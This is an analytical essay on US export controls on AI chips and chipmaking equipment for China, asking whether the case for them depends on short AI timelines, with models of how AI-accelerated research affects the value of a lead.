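# Do AI Export Controls and Race Policies Depend on Short Timelines?

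## What the controls restrict and which forecasts they rest on

The United States uses export controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. Export controls forbid companies and individuals to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, and the present set dates from October 2022. Many defenders of the controls expect AI to transform the economy and the military balance within a few years, and argue that China should be short of chips when that happens. If they are wrong about the date, the controls may still be wise, or they may prove an expensive way of pushing China to build its own chip industry.

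### AI chips, memory and lithography

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running a large AI model involves. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading GPUs, and analysts often measure the power of other chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. "Compute" usually means the total computing power available to train and run models.

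BIS defines "advanced" chips by numerical thresholds, which it has changed over time. In 2022 the thresholds covered how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by cutting the data link on its models for China from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these modified chips, the H800, for its language model. In 2023 BIS switched to total processing performance and performance density (roughly, processing power for a given area of chip), and the H800 then needed a licence too.

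A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking memory chips right beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and China makes little. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Huawei, the Chinese company behind the Ascend AI chips.

Lithography uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use shorter wavelengths than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so they print finer features. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. But DUV machines can print finer features than they were designed to through multi-patterning, which breaks a complex pattern into several simpler exposures. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from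 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares this to overlaying several rough stencils to get one detailed picture. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, used multi-patterning to reach the "7 nanometre" generation of chips in 2022, which surprised many experts. But every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error.

The supply chain therefore depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the processor, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it, the Korean firms supply the memory, and TSMC needs ASML's machines to print its most advanced chips. American companies also sell many of the other machines in a modern chip factory and much of the design software. Unlike buyers of most goods, a buyer refused by one of these companies often cannot go to another seller, so a government that can restrict a handful of companies can withhold the product. Chip controls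 block finished processors, while equipment controls block the machines used to make them, along with parts and servicing for those machines.

### How American rules reach foreign factories

Most of those companies are not American, and the US government binds them through the foreign direct product rule. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may never enter the United States, but it counts as a direct product of American technology because TSMC's factory contains American machines and its customers design with American software. If the chip is also powerful enough to be on the controlled list, and the seller knows or has reason to know that it is bound for China, the seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The preamble to the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains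 that each version of the rule covers a particular combination of items, destinations, users and uses.

The foreign direct product rule dates to 1959, and for decades it applied mainly to military goods. In 2020 the first Trump administration applied it to Huawei, so that any company anywhere that used American technology to make chips for Huawei came under American rules. The October 2022 controls extended the rule to AI chips and supercomputers for China, and in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to chipmaking machines. A machine made outside the United States can now fall under the rule because it contains a chip from a factory that uses American tools, and BIS officials advised exporters to presume that any chip comes from such a factory. Since hardly any modern machine works without a chip, the rule can reach almost all chipmaking machines. BIS exempted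 sellers in listed partner countries and in countries with equivalent controls, which gives allies a reason to adopt matching rules.

The controls also include the Entity List, which names companies to which exporters may not sell controlled goods without a licence. Since 2022, American citizens and firms have also needed a licence to support the most advanced chip factories in China, so the controls cover servicing chipmaking machines as well as selling them.

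### The main steps since 2022

The dates down to May 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service except where another source appears.

- October 2022: BIS required licences for advanced AI chips, and for chipmaking equipment bound for advanced factories in China.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the chip thresholds to catch processors that Nvidia had trimmed for China, and listed more equipment.
- December 2024: BIS issued two rules, which restricted HBM and more equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List. They were two of the four large updates that Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, count in the Biden administration's last months.
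- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a step that the law firm Miller & Chevalier calls an informal rescission.
- December 2025: President Trump announced on December 8, by Pillsbury's account, that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China for a 25% fee to the government.
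- November 2026: BIS required licences for chips destined for data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

BIS loosened its controls in January 2026, when the H200 decision took effect and replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes. BIS tightened them again that November with a rule that also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to a law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, the Diffusion Rule had stayed on the books for a year and a half without anyone enforcing it.

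### What officials said the controls were for

A reader who knows the controls only from arguments about superintelligence may be surprised by the official reasons. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release that launched the policy, officials gave these:

- China uses such chips to build advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction.
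- The chips make its military planning, logistics and autonomous systems faster and more accurate.
- The Chinese state uses them in human rights abuses, surveillance of its own citizens among them.

None of this depends on a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the military balance as much as the industrial revolution did. Sources often call roughly the same thing "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence". A weapons laboratory can use a supercomputer to simulate a warhead even if AI never matches people at most work. The official documents also use a horizon far longer than a few years. In the 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tied the equipment controls to the Chinese Communist Party's aim of having a world-class military by 2049.

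This evidence is limited because the export control law of 2018 directs the government to restrict goods that could make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". Officials therefore had good reason to justify the rules in military terms, whatever their other aims. They did have another aim. Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm's advisory on the first rules, reports that BIS connected them with a remark by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Keeping a lead is a different aim from keeping a chip out of a missile programme, and its value depends on what the leader can do with the lead and when.

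The official language has since moved closer to AI itself. The 2024 rule already mentions large AI models that could change the nature of warfare or help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the November 2026 rule, which describes its aim as undermining Chinese companies' use of American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). Officials gave no date by which such models would become decisive, but they are defending the controls by what AI models can do, which makes it harder to avoid relying on the forecasts.

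### Four forecasts that often travel together

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), gives the fullest statement of the dispute about dates. It describes two futures. In one, transformative AI arrives within two or three years, while China still lacks chips, and the controls constrain it when it matters most. In the other, transformative AI takes ten years or more, China has built its own chip industry, and the controls have mostly cost American firms revenue. The contrast is useful, but each future combines several predictions. There are at least four, and a person can hold almost any combination of them.

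A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching people at most cognitive work. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, forecast very powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, and 2026 is nearly over. ICLE also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who added a few years to company heads' dates to account for their incentives and arrived at 2030 or a little later.

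Takeoff speed is how fast AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. It is separate from the timeline, though the two are easy to confuse because people who expect AI soon often expect it to accelerate as well. AI could reach human level in 2028 and improve gradually for twenty years, or reach it in 2045 and pass far beyond it within months. Takeoff speed affects how much a lead is worth. A country six months ahead may pull further ahead if each advance speeds up the next, but otherwise its lead probably stays at about six months.

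Developing a model first gives a country little advantage if followers can always copy it cheaply. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to compete with OpenAI's o1, after a training run that reportedly cost $5–6 million, excluding research and staff. However, semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel argues in ICLE's brief that training a model does almost nothing by itself; growth and military power come from running it on a large scale, which takes a great deal of compute. On this view, a country could copy every American model and still lack the hardware to put them to work. Easy copying is therefore a more serious problem for a policy of inventing things first than for a policy of denying chips.

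The last forecast is how soon China will make enough good chips of its own, and the hard part is the quantity. SMIC had 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 without any EUV machine, but Gregory Allen, an export control specialist at CSIS, estimated its output at only the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks SMIC will not get much further until a Chinese supplier builds an EUV machine, but CSIS warns against assuming that China must follow the Western route. China's government adopted a plan in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so the controls did not create that ambition, though they may have changed the pace.

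Which of ICLE's two futures occurs depends less on the date of transformative AI than on whether it arrives before China can supply itself with advanced chips. The controls have their best chance of working if it does. That would be the case if transformative AI arrived in 2028 and Chinese self-sufficiency in 2033, but also if they arrived in 2040 and 2045, although everyone would then bear the policy's costs for twelve more years. The claim that time works against the controls is also disputed. CSIS argues nearly the opposite. It says China can scrape together enough processors to match today's largest training runs, but could not get enough if a single frontier model needs millions of them by 2030, as some experts estimate.

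### Race policy, the critical window and the question

A race policy is one that its supporters justify by the need to reach advanced AI before a rival. Examples include denying the rival chips and speeding up development at home. CSIS treats these as two halves of one strategy and reports the reasoning behind it, which is that the first country to reach AGI will found a "hundred-year dynasty". That reasoning assumes a critical window, a limited period in which a lead in AI settles the long-run balance of power. A short timeline does not guarantee such a window, because transformative AI could arrive next year and spread to every large country within three years. A window exists only if something, usually thought to be a fast takeoff or slow copying by rivals, turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. It could also open late, for example in the 2040s.

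Suppose two futures differ only in when transformative AI arrives, which is within a few years in the first and after a decade or more in the second. A policy depends on short timelines if it is the best available choice in the first future but not in the second. If it is the best choice in both, it does not depend on short timelines, even if all its supporters believe in them. A policy that is worse than some alternative in both futures has a different flaw.

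The test has to be applied to each measure separately because the results can differ. Thompson, for example, would drop the controls on finished chips and tighten those on equipment. The results can also differ between 2022 and today. In 2022, the United States could still choose whether to start. Chinese firms have since spent four years and a great deal of money on replacements, which they would be unlikely to abandon if the United States lifted the controls.

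## Arguments about whether the controls need a near deadline

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for a near deadline in two pieces in January 2025. He wrote the first, a Wall Street Journal article titled *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. They argued that restrictions on chipmaking machines could give the United States a head start "during a critical window". Later that month DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and people asked whether cheap Chinese models had made the controls pointless. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that these models had made the controls more important.

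### The critical-window argument

Between them, the two pieces make these claims:

1. Models improve steadily as companies spend more compute on training them. Amodei's illustration is a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40% and a $100 million model that solves 60%.
2. Efficiency gains do not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training a better model.
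3. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
4. American companies will have those chips. China cannot make comparable ones soon, and well-enforced controls can stop it from importing millions of them.
5. AI systems can help to build better AI systems, so a temporary lead may become a lasting one.
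6. Democracies should hold that lead, because the Chinese government would use it for military dominance.

Amodei makes the claim about efficiency in response to DeepSeek. He guesses that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. He also puts DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 is built on, about a factor of two behind the leading American models. A Chinese model that cost an eighth as much to train as year-old American ones would therefore fit the trend. American companies can use the same techniques to train better models, so the number of chips still matters.

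He argues that the controls can work even if tens of thousands of chips are smuggled. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, and some of them were probably smuggled. He thinks smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

The claim about a lasting lead is the weakest. In the essay, Amodei calls such a lead a possibility and says it is unclear whether American dominance would last. In their article, he and Pottinger go further and predict that whoever advances most in the next four years will be much stronger for decades, but they support this only with a clause about AI gains compounding. Amodei's other reason for denying China chips does not depend on compounding. He expects that if both countries had equally good AI, China would put more of its talent and money into military uses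 and could pull ahead that way. That worry applies whenever the technology arrives.

Only one of the six claims contains a date, and the other five would still hold if that date were later, as long as China was still short of good chips. Amodei and Pottinger give a reason to think the shortage might last, citing the head of ASML, who said the restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chipmaking. If he is right, the American head start lasts until between 2035 and 2040, far longer than their four years.

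Anthropic has since restated the case with 2028 as the horizon, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028*. The company acknowledges that Chinese labs have stayed close, which it blames on loopholes in the controls and on "distillation attacks", in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Distillation is a problem for the original argument on any timeline, because it makes the controls less effective at limiting the quality of China's models, even if they still limit how much China can run them.

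A defender of the controls can also argue for them without giving a date. In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) argued that compute is likely to decide the competition because frontier AI rewards scale, and that the controls are helping to push China's chips further behind America's. This explains how the United States might stay ahead, but not how much being ahead matters, which usually depends on a belief about timelines or takeoff.

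### If AI takes ten years or more

Dylan Patel gave the standard reversal of this argument in February 2025, in an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*. If the economy keeps changing at the pace of the last twenty years, he said, the controls are "absolutely guaranteeing that China will win long-term". Nathan Lambert, the other guest, said China would pour money into its own chip industry, eventually have more capacity than the rest of the world, and sell its chips everywhere, perhaps with subsidies. Meanwhile, Nvidia and TSMC would lose Chinese sales that would have helped pay for their next generation. Patel puts the cost of a single leading-edge factory at $30–40 billion or more, and rising.

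Patel does not oppose the controls, though people quote him as if he did. He expects AI to change society massively in the short to medium term and thinks compute is the only area where the United States can gain a large advantage. China has at least as many engineers and builds power plants faster. He puts the dividing line somewhere between five and ten years.

His expectations about cost also make the date of AGI's arrival less important than it first appears. He thinks AI might reach a level that deserves to be called AGI in 2027 or 2028 but still cost too much for wide use. At the time of the interview, an ordinary ChatGPT question cost cents to answer, while a hard reasoning puzzle cost $5 to $20. He expected harder tasks to cost thousands of dollars or more. If so, a chip shortage would hurt most in the years after AGI arrives, when far more people would want to run the new systems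 than could.

Lambert would drop the threshold. No realistic control can stop a Chinese lab from getting the 2,000 or so chips that DeepSeek used to train V3, but controls can make it hard to find 100,000 chips to serve a popular product. He thinks limiting how much AI China can run is an easier goal than settling what counts as AGI. The controls would then have some effect every year, with or without a deadline. If AI progresses slowly, though, that effect is ordinary economic harm to China, and the United States loses sales to achieve it. Patel calls that trade "really dumb" in an economy growing at two or three percent.

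Ben Thompson fits the reversal less well. The ICLE brief, which calls timelines the "most crucial factor", illustrates its ten-year scenario by quoting his complaint that the ban plants the seeds of competition in an industry the United States dominates. But in January 2025, Thompson wrote in his newsletter, Stratechery, that AGI definitely seemed close.

In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Ben Thompson proposes freeing chip sales, tightening the equipment controls, and letting Huawei manufacture at TSMC. His main reason is that a China dependent on Taiwan's factories has more to lose from attacking Taiwan. He also wants to remove the pressure on Chinese firms to build an alternative to CUDA, the software that ties programmers to Nvidia. He admits that tighter equipment controls could create Chinese competitors in equipment, just as he objects that chip controls do in chips.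 He was not certain about any of this, and in Stratechery's *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs* he allowed that ending the chip ban might be a mistake, though Stratechery later called Trump's approval of H200 sales a good decision.

Amodei and Thompson both thought powerful AI was near but wanted opposite policies on chips, so timelines cannot be the deciding factor between them. ICLE has a stronger case when it asks officials to state their forecasts openly and revisit them. It also cites evidence that weakens half of the reversal. SemiAnalysis, Patel's own research firm, found that American equipment makers replaced lost Chinese business with other customers within a few quarters, so the argument about lost revenue may be stronger for chips than for equipment.

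A year later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) made the argument about dates most plainly. It argued that a strict blockade made sense if superintelligence was only a few years away and needed chips that only the United States had. Otherwise, the blockade would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little gain. Brookings thought the second case applied because AI progress had plateaued. It was wrong about the plateau, and models improved rapidly through the rest of 2026. But rapid progress does not by itself justify the blockade. A few years' delay would also have to give the first country to build superintelligence a permanent advantage, and the blockade would have to actually delay China. On the last point, Brookings notes that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, a capable coding model,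 entirely on Chinese chips.

### Too late if soon, beside the point if late

Some critics think chip policy fails whether transformative AI arrives soon or late. If it arrives soon, they argue, the location of the chips is already settled, because new factories and power stations take most of a decade to make a difference. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and took more than four years to start volume production there.

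The critics expect that if AI arrives gradually, it will spread everywhere before differences in growth add up to a decisive advantage. If AI adds between one and five percentage points to annual growth, the countries that gain most will be those that use it most, wherever the chips were made. Chips are a form of capital and tend to move to where they earn the most, so a ban works like a heavy tax that smugglers will pay. Cheap electricity could also make up for poor chips. A chip that is a quarter as efficient can still compete at running models if power costs less than a quarter as much. This calculation leaves out the price of the extra chips and assumes China can get enough of them.

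Defenders of export controls answer that the controls matter most if advanced AI arrives neither very soon nor very late. They think China is unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before about 2035, so the United States would have an advantage if advanced AI arrived at any time between 2025 and 2035. They also argue that the controls can work even if some chips get through. With ten times as much compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents even if Chinese models were just as good. Defenders compare the controls to the sanctions on Russian oil, which were widely evaded but still forced Russia to sell at a discount of $15–20 a barrel in 2024 and 2025.

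They also argue that using AI can't be separated from owning chips, because a company that rents computing power abroad has less control over it and needs a foreign government's permission. The November 2026 rule on renting compute to Chinese companies shows how quickly that permission can become uncertain.

These replies answer part of the objection well. New American factories would probably come too late to decide a race that ends in 2028, but a ban on selling finished chips takes effect much sooner. It is also hard to argue that chips trade like any other commodity, because buyers cannot easily check a foreign chip for hidden back doors and rented chips are a poor substitute for owned ones.

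Other parts of the objection still hold. New equipment controls take about five years to affect AI models, so they offer little to anyone who expects the decisive moment by 2029 or 2030. On long timelines, Chinese state investment may overcome the controls, although defenders think the lack of EUV machines could hold China back well into the 2030s. The critics also raise a problem that is unrelated to lags and that chip counts do not address. If powerful AI is near and the main danger is that people lose control of it, the two governments will need to cooperate, and a fight over hardware makes that harder.

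### Which controls could work in time

The lags differ because the controls act at different points in the supply chain. Losing the ability to buy chips limits how many users a company can serve almost at once. The effect on its new models takes roughly one to two years, because the company would have needed six to twelve months to buy and install the chips and another six to eighteen months to train and refine a model on them.

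Equipment controls take longer to have an effect because a chip factory keeps the machines it already has. The shortage appears when the factory tries to expand or to print finer features. The Netherlands has withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, and SMIC's difficulties without them were clear by about 2023. It then takes another year or two for a shortage of chips to make AI weaker or scarcer. The lags for controls on memory and design software probably fall between those for chips and machines. These lags are informed estimates, but they are good enough to compare possible arrival dates, counting from the end of 2026.

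| Transformative AI arrives in | New limits on chips | New limits on chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (2027) | Could reduce how much AI China runs, but mostly too late to affect training | Too late; only the limits of earlier years matter |
| 5 years (2031) | In time, after several years of shortage | Only just in time |
| 10 years (2036) | Useful only if Chinese chips are still worse or scarce | In time, and probably at their most useful |
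| 20 years (2046) | Little effect unless the gap has lasted two decades | Depends on whether China has built its own EUV machines |

Chip controls work quickly but weaken as China's industry grows, while equipment controls work slowly and affect how fast that industry grows. Expecting AI in 2036 is therefore a fairly good reason to want new equipment controls, but expecting it in 2027 is not. ICLE's ten-year future is a strong argument against chip controls and a much weaker one against equipment controls. Thompson's combination of open chip sales and strict equipment controls fits a long timeline fairly well, though he did not have a long timeline himself.

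Because the lag on chips is short, the United States can also choose when to act. A government confident that AI will not arrive before 2036 could sell chips now and stop around 2033. But the chips sold in the few years before the cutoff would keep working, and seven years of growing trade would create a powerful lobby against stopping. The government would also have to predict AI's arrival early enough to stop sales in time.

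### Control, diffusion and leverage

The same beliefs about timing shape the argument over selling to countries other than China. In a 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Sam Winter-Levy drew on dozens of interviews to describe three strategies for exporting AI technology. He focuses mainly on countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and India, so a person could favour open sales to them and still want to restrict sales to China.

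Control means keeping the best chips and models within a small group of close allies. Its supporters tend to expect dramatic and perhaps sudden advances within a few years, which makes even a short delay to a rival valuable. They also worry about where data centres are located, because a host government that believed a breakthrough was near could steal the models or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

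Supporters of diffusion want American technology in as many markets as possible. Some are companies that would make the sales. Many of the others expect AI to take decades to spread through economies and armies, much as electricity did. On that view, adopting AI widely matters more than inventing it first, and a supplier that holds back loses customers it may never win back.

Leverage means selling in return for concessions, such as better security at data centres or a promise to drop Huawei's equipment. Winter-Levy does not tie this strategy to a particular forecast, but it requires AI to arrive late enough for negotiations to finish and the United States to remain the best supplier until they do. Licences for Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42 took so long that, according to Emirati sources, Chinese officials cited the delay as proof that the United States was unreliable.

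Advocates of selling chips have their own deadline. Carnegie Endowment interviewees who favour diffusion want to win foreign markets before Chinese chip companies can supply them, and those who favour leverage want to use it before it declines. The same reasoning appears in the debate about selling to China itself. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a "window of opportunity" to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. This window closes when Chinese chips become good enough, regardless of what AI can do by then. If that takes until 2040, selling chips is no more urgent than denying them.

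It may already be too late to keep China dependent on American chips by selling them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* agrees with critics that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, but doubts that the United States can undo this by selling again, because Beijing does not want to depend on American technology. The sales may also bring less influence than their supporters hope. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that a large share of the chip market does not automatically bring a large share of the market for models or applications.

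Governments can mix the strategies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, describe the rule as an attempt to balance control, the promotion of American products and leverage over other countries. The number of chips sold can matter as much as whether sales are allowed. When Trump approved H200 sales, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that selling millions of chips could upend the AI race, while selling a limited number and using each shipment as a bargaining tool would have much smaller effects.

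Both sides in much of this dispute accept that China's AI chips are worse than America's and that China makes too few of them. Amodei and Pottinger conclude that the controls are working and should be tighter, whereas ITIF concludes that the United States should sell while it still has the better product. Both inferences are reasonable, and which policy is better depends on how long the gap will last and how much the controls themselves have shortened it. Argument alone cannot settle those questions about factories and machines, or show that AI gains compound strongly enough to make a lead of a year or two permanent.

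## Models of what a lead in AI is worth at different speeds of progress

Dario Amodei's argument depends on a temporary lead in AI becoming a lasting one, because AI systems would help build better AI systems. Researchers have since tried to model this process. Their models do not settle whether he is right, but they show that the early arrival of advanced AI is not enough to make a lead decisive. How fast AI is improving when it arrives and whether the follower can copy the leader matter much more.

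### How long a chip shortage delays a rival

The simplest calculation uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a better algorithm lets a company train the same model on half the chips, the company's effective compute has doubled without adding any chips.

Suppose that American and Chinese companies have equally good algorithms, that effective compute grows g-fold a year in both countries, and that China always has R times less computing power. To reach today's American level, China has to grow R-fold. That takes:

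delay in years = ln R / ln g

A tenfold handicap causes a delay of one year if g is 10 and about 1.7 years if g is 4. The recent rate is close to the faster of these, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The actual handicap may be smaller. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%, which makes R about 5.

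| China's handicap | Growth of 4x a year | Growth of 10x a year | Growth of 100x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times less compute | 14 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times less | 20 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 100 times less | 40 months | 24 months | 12 months |

The formula does not depend on the calendar date. If growth is tenfold a year, a tenfold handicap delays China by one year whether it is 2027 or 2040, as long as the gap in chips has not closed.

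The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI progresses. If capability doubles every year, the leading country's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. This is why people who expect a fast takeoff care so much about small leads.

But faster progress also shortens the delay that a given chip shortage causes, and in this simple model the two effects cancel exactly. The United States has R times China's effective compute at any moment, however fast both are growing. A six-month lead can be worth a factor of 64 only if something other than the chip ratio keeps China six months behind, such as the time it takes to copy a new model.

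A short delay also leaves less time to use the advantage. An army that needs two years to bring a new weapon into service gains little from being four months ahead, unless AI shortens those two years as well. Nobody knows how much power a country would gain from a given increase in effective compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimate Davidson and Houlden use, thinks a millionfold increase might mean a thousand times as many AI systems, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Whether that would let a country disarm a nuclear rival depends on submarines and missiles, which these models leave out.

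### When AI speeds up AI research

So far both countries have grown at the same steady rate. The argument for a lasting lead is that the leader's rate would rise first. Its AI systems would take over AI research and find better algorithms. The same chips could then run more and better automated researchers, which would find the next improvements sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort, which works against this speedup.

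Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has published several models of this loop. In an early one, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. His newer models focus on software and on a number called r. A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to research (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

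If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. That more than doubles the effort available for the next round, so progress accelerates even if nobody adds chips. In Davidson's illustration, the curves with r above 1 rise sharply five to eight months after AI takes over the research. If r is below 1, each round yields less than the one before and the acceleration dies out.

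The value of a lead changes at the same threshold. If neither side copies the other, both have a fixed stock of chips, and r is 0.5, a country with a tenth of the chips ends up with software about a tenth as efficient. Its total disadvantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold and then stops growing. With r above 1, the leader's software improves faster and faster while the follower's is still improving slowly, and the gap keeps growing until the leader runs out of improvements. The follower can then catch up in software, leaving only the gap in chips.

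Davidson and Houlden estimate how large such a software explosion would be. Their model depends on r, on the initial boost from automating research, on the distance to the limits of software, and on how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. They give about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At the recent growth rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that increase came evenly over one year, a six-month lead would be worth a factor of about 32, compared with about 3 at the ordinary pace. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

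AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or helping to build and run the factories that make them. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and an explosion involving the whole supply chain to spread power across many. Chip controls look strongest in the software case, because the chips each side already owns largely determine how much research its AI systems can do. An explosion that depends on factories would take longer and would favor countries with a lot of industrial capacity, such as China.

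### What AI companies reported in 2026

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With other developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

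Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace means that effective compute grows a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold. If Chinese companies sped up equally, a tenfold disadvantage in effective compute would put them six months behind instead of twelve. If they stayed at the old pace, the gap would widen from tenfold to a hundredfold within a year. A speed-up at Anthropic therefore strengthens the case for a lasting lead only if it does not soon spread to China, which METR's study of one American company could not establish.

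In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, infers how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Extra labour has a limited effect if experiments need chips as much as they need people, so she calculates that doubling overall progress might take a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. She warns that this could compound very quickly. Her calculation is also a reason to think that chips still matter when AI does the research, because a country with many automated researchers but few chips for experiments would run into the same limit.

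The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Evidence on bottlenecks and diminishing returns bears most directly on r, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

OpenAI found that in October its agents, working without human help, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall research progress will probably lag behind such figures, and adds that people still set priorities and judge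 which results to pursue.

It is hard to put one number on the speed of progress because different measures of OpenAI's work give different rates. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text before developers refine the model. METR estimates that OpenAI has been reducing this loss four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Improvement in OpenAI's scores on tests of ability did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

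Google has stayed close to both companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the leaders. If faster research at Anthropic were already producing a runaway lead, Google might have fallen behind. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only released models, and companies keep stronger ones for internal use.

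Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models on the result. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to make these judgments, they will limit how fast the loop of AI speeding up AI research can run.

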